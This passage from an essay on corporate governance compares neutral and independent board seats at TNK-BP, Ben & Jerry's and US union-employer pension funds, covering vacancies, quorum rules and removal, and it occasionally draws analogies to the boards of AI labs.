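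A court and a tribunal did more than TNK-BP's independent directors to settle the dispute between BP and AAR. Britain's High Court blocked BP's deal with Rosneft in February 2011 while BP and AAR went to arbitration. In March, the TNK-BP board met in Paris to consider whether TNK-BP should take BP's place in the deal, and voted on two proposals. *TNK-BP Board Offers No Solution in Standoff* (Amos, 2011) describes how the directors split.

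| Proposal | BP's four directors | AAR's four directors | The three independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| From management: TNK-BP replaces BP in both the share swap and the exploration | Against | For | For |
| From BP: TNK-BP replaces BP in the exploration only | For | Against | At least two against |

Management's proposal won seven of eleven votes but failed because the 2009 agreement required unanimity for certain matters, including large acquisitions. The owners had made the independent directors a swing vote, but on these matters the independents could only block a proposal, not carry one.

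BP's proposal could have had at most five votes, so it failed under any rule. The independents decided the outcome if a simple majority was enough, but if the proposal also needed unanimity, AAR's four votes would have blocked it anyway.

These votes fit the prediction that the independents would lean toward AAR, whose part-owner Fridman ran TNK-BP. They would also make sense if the independents sincerely thought they were doing what was good for the company. TNK-BP argued that giving up the share swap would weaken its bargaining position with Rosneft, and AAR pointed out that BP would become a large shareholder in a competitor. But BP worried about financial and technical risk, and Rosneft said it had never considered TNK-BP as a partner because the company lacked the skills. Two votes on one Saturday aren't enough to show whether the independents favored AAR or were judging the company's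 interests impartially.

Schröder and Leng announced their resignations on December 9, 2011. A person with knowledge of the decision told The Moscow Times that, at the same meeting, the board considered possible legal claims against the rival owners over the failed Rosneft deal. Neither man gave an official reason for resigning. As outsiders, they may not have wanted to help decide whether the company should sue one of its two owners, but that is a guess.

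### Eleven months without a quorum

TNK-BP's charter required all eleven directors, including three independents, for the board to make a decision, so the resignations would have mattered much less under the German rule. The company cancelled a meeting due in February 2012 and planned to hire a search firm to find replacements, according to The Moscow Times' *TNK-BP Board Meeting Off* (2012).

In May BP's nominee, the former Shell executive Evert Henkes, joined Shokhin on the board. The board still had only ten members, so the company cancelled another meeting and postponed its quarterly dividend (Neftegaz.ru, 2012). Without the eleventh director, the board also could not appoint senior managers or approve strategic deals worth more than $100 million, according to Neftegaz.ru's *BP Directors Propose $1 billion TNK-BP Dividend* (2012). It could still pay extra dividends if all ten directors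 agreed.

In July, BP proposed an extra TNK-BP dividend of $1 billion, and AAR blocked it, saying that the money was better kept in the company (Amos (2012), *AAR Blocks TNK-BP Dividend Payout*). AAR gave up its own half of the payout, but it was also bidding for BP's stake at the time, and BP might have been more willing to sell if it received less cash from TNK-BP. A board vacancy can therefore hurt both sides and still favor the more patient one.

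The dispute ended when Rosneft agreed to buy out both owners. On November 8, 2012, BP and AAR agreed to change the company's articles so that the board could work without the missing independent, as AAR (2012) announced. They could have agreed to that change at any point in the previous eleven months, but did so only after their dispute had ended.

The arbitration mentioned in the embassy cable evidently didn't produce a third independent director in time. The final agreement may have dropped it or limited it to the first appointments, or neither owner may have pressed for it.

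### Ben & Jerry's, with nobody in the middle

The mission directors at Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker, have lasted much longer than TNK-BP's independents, but they were never neutral and would correspond to the mission side of an AI lab's board. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the brand in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. They also choose their own successors, according to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

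For two decades, any disputes between Unilever and Ben & Jerry's independent directors stayed private. Then in 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several US state pension funds sold their Unilever holdings. Unilever's shares lost more than a fifth of their value in six months, though some of that fall was probably unrelated to the dispute.

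In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The directors had wanted to end those sales, so they were left further from their goal than before. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his coauthor Idan Reiter use this history to warn that people appointed to protect a company's mission can hurt both its investors and the mission. Fried told Gioino that the directors "could do whatever they wanted" and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. He prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of investors can end the trust, because he expects trustees who know this to back down before a fight starts.

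A neutral director is another, milder way to restrain a mission bloc, since she can also vote with it. Whether one would have helped here is uncertain. The choice was close to yes or no, which left little room for mediation. But the mission directors would have had to persuade her before announcing anything, and Unilever could have made its case to someone other than its opponents.

Unilever also dismissed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, and said it had informed the independent board. The directors, like the Dow Jones committee, seem to have learned of a leadership change rather than helped to decide it. Jerry Greenfield, one of the brand's founders, quit during the public dispute.

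At Ben & Jerry's, the mission directors and the owner fought in 2025 and 2026 over who could sit on the board. The power to choose successors does little good if the owner can rule that a person doesn't qualify. The company had no one whom both sides had accepted in advance to rule on a director's eligibility. German coal and steel companies avoid part of this problem because the law lists the disqualifying ties and a judge must approve the removal of the neutral eleventh board member.

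### An umpire for a single dispute

In the United States, the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 gives unions and employers equal representation among the trustees of the pension and welfare funds they run together, and the two sides may add neutral trustees whom both accept. If the trustees deadlock over how to administer a fund and no neutral has the power to break the tie, the two sides must agree on an impartial umpire. If they fail to agree within a reasonable time, either side can ask a federal district court to appoint one.

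Neither side controls the court that can appoint an umpire, so a side gains little by rejecting every candidate. TNK-BP's owners had no comparable way to fill their vacancy, or at least none that worked.

The umpire's job ends with the decision, so neither side can threaten to withhold renewal. But the umpire starts out knowing little about the fund and depends on what the two sides present. Arranging for an umpire also takes time. A fund that keeps paying the same benefits while it waits may suffer little harm, but if an AI lab's managers can release a system unless the board stops them, they could release it before the umpire decides.

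The rule covers only deadlocks over a fund's administration, so a side that expects to lose can argue that the rule doesn't cover the dispute. The trustees should also disagree less about their fund's purpose than a lab's directors do about the lab's, because both sides must run the fund for the same employees and their families.

### Which rules went with a neutral who lasted

The table leaves out the Bullock plan, which never took effect. Ben & Jerry's is there for comparison, although its directors aren't neutral.

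| Arrangement | When the seat is empty | Who can remove the person | Length of service | Who outside the two sides can fill the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German coal and steel | The board can act with six of eleven members | A court, for good cause | Seat in use since 1951; no term in the Act | No one directly; a court can force shareholders to pick from the committee's names |
| TNK-BP | Most decisions stop | Never tested, as both men resigned | Almost three years for two of the three | Possibly an arbitrator, under the 2008 deal |
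| Ben & Jerry's | The remaining directors choose | Owner could not do so easily; disputed in 2025 and 2026 | Board in place since 2000 | No one |
| Union and employer funds | Trustees stay deadlocked until an umpire decides | Seldom an issue, as the job ends with the decision | One dispute | A federal court, if either side asks |

Only the first two arrangements put a jointly accepted person on a company board for years at a time. The German seat has survived under rules that let the board work without its neutral member, prevent that member's dismissal without a judge, and eventually fill a vacancy. TNK-BP's board could not work with its neutral seats empty, so two resignations shut it down.

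Two cases are too few to show which rule made the difference. The German seat rests on a law that shareholders and unions can't change by agreement, and that may matter more than any clause in the law. TNK-BP's independent directors served while its two owners were fighting each other in court and in arbitration, and one was trying to buy the other out. Better quorum rules would have kept the company paying dividends, but might not have kept Schröder and Leng on the board.

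The German record also concerns the seat, and near-unanimous votes can't show which way the people in it leaned.
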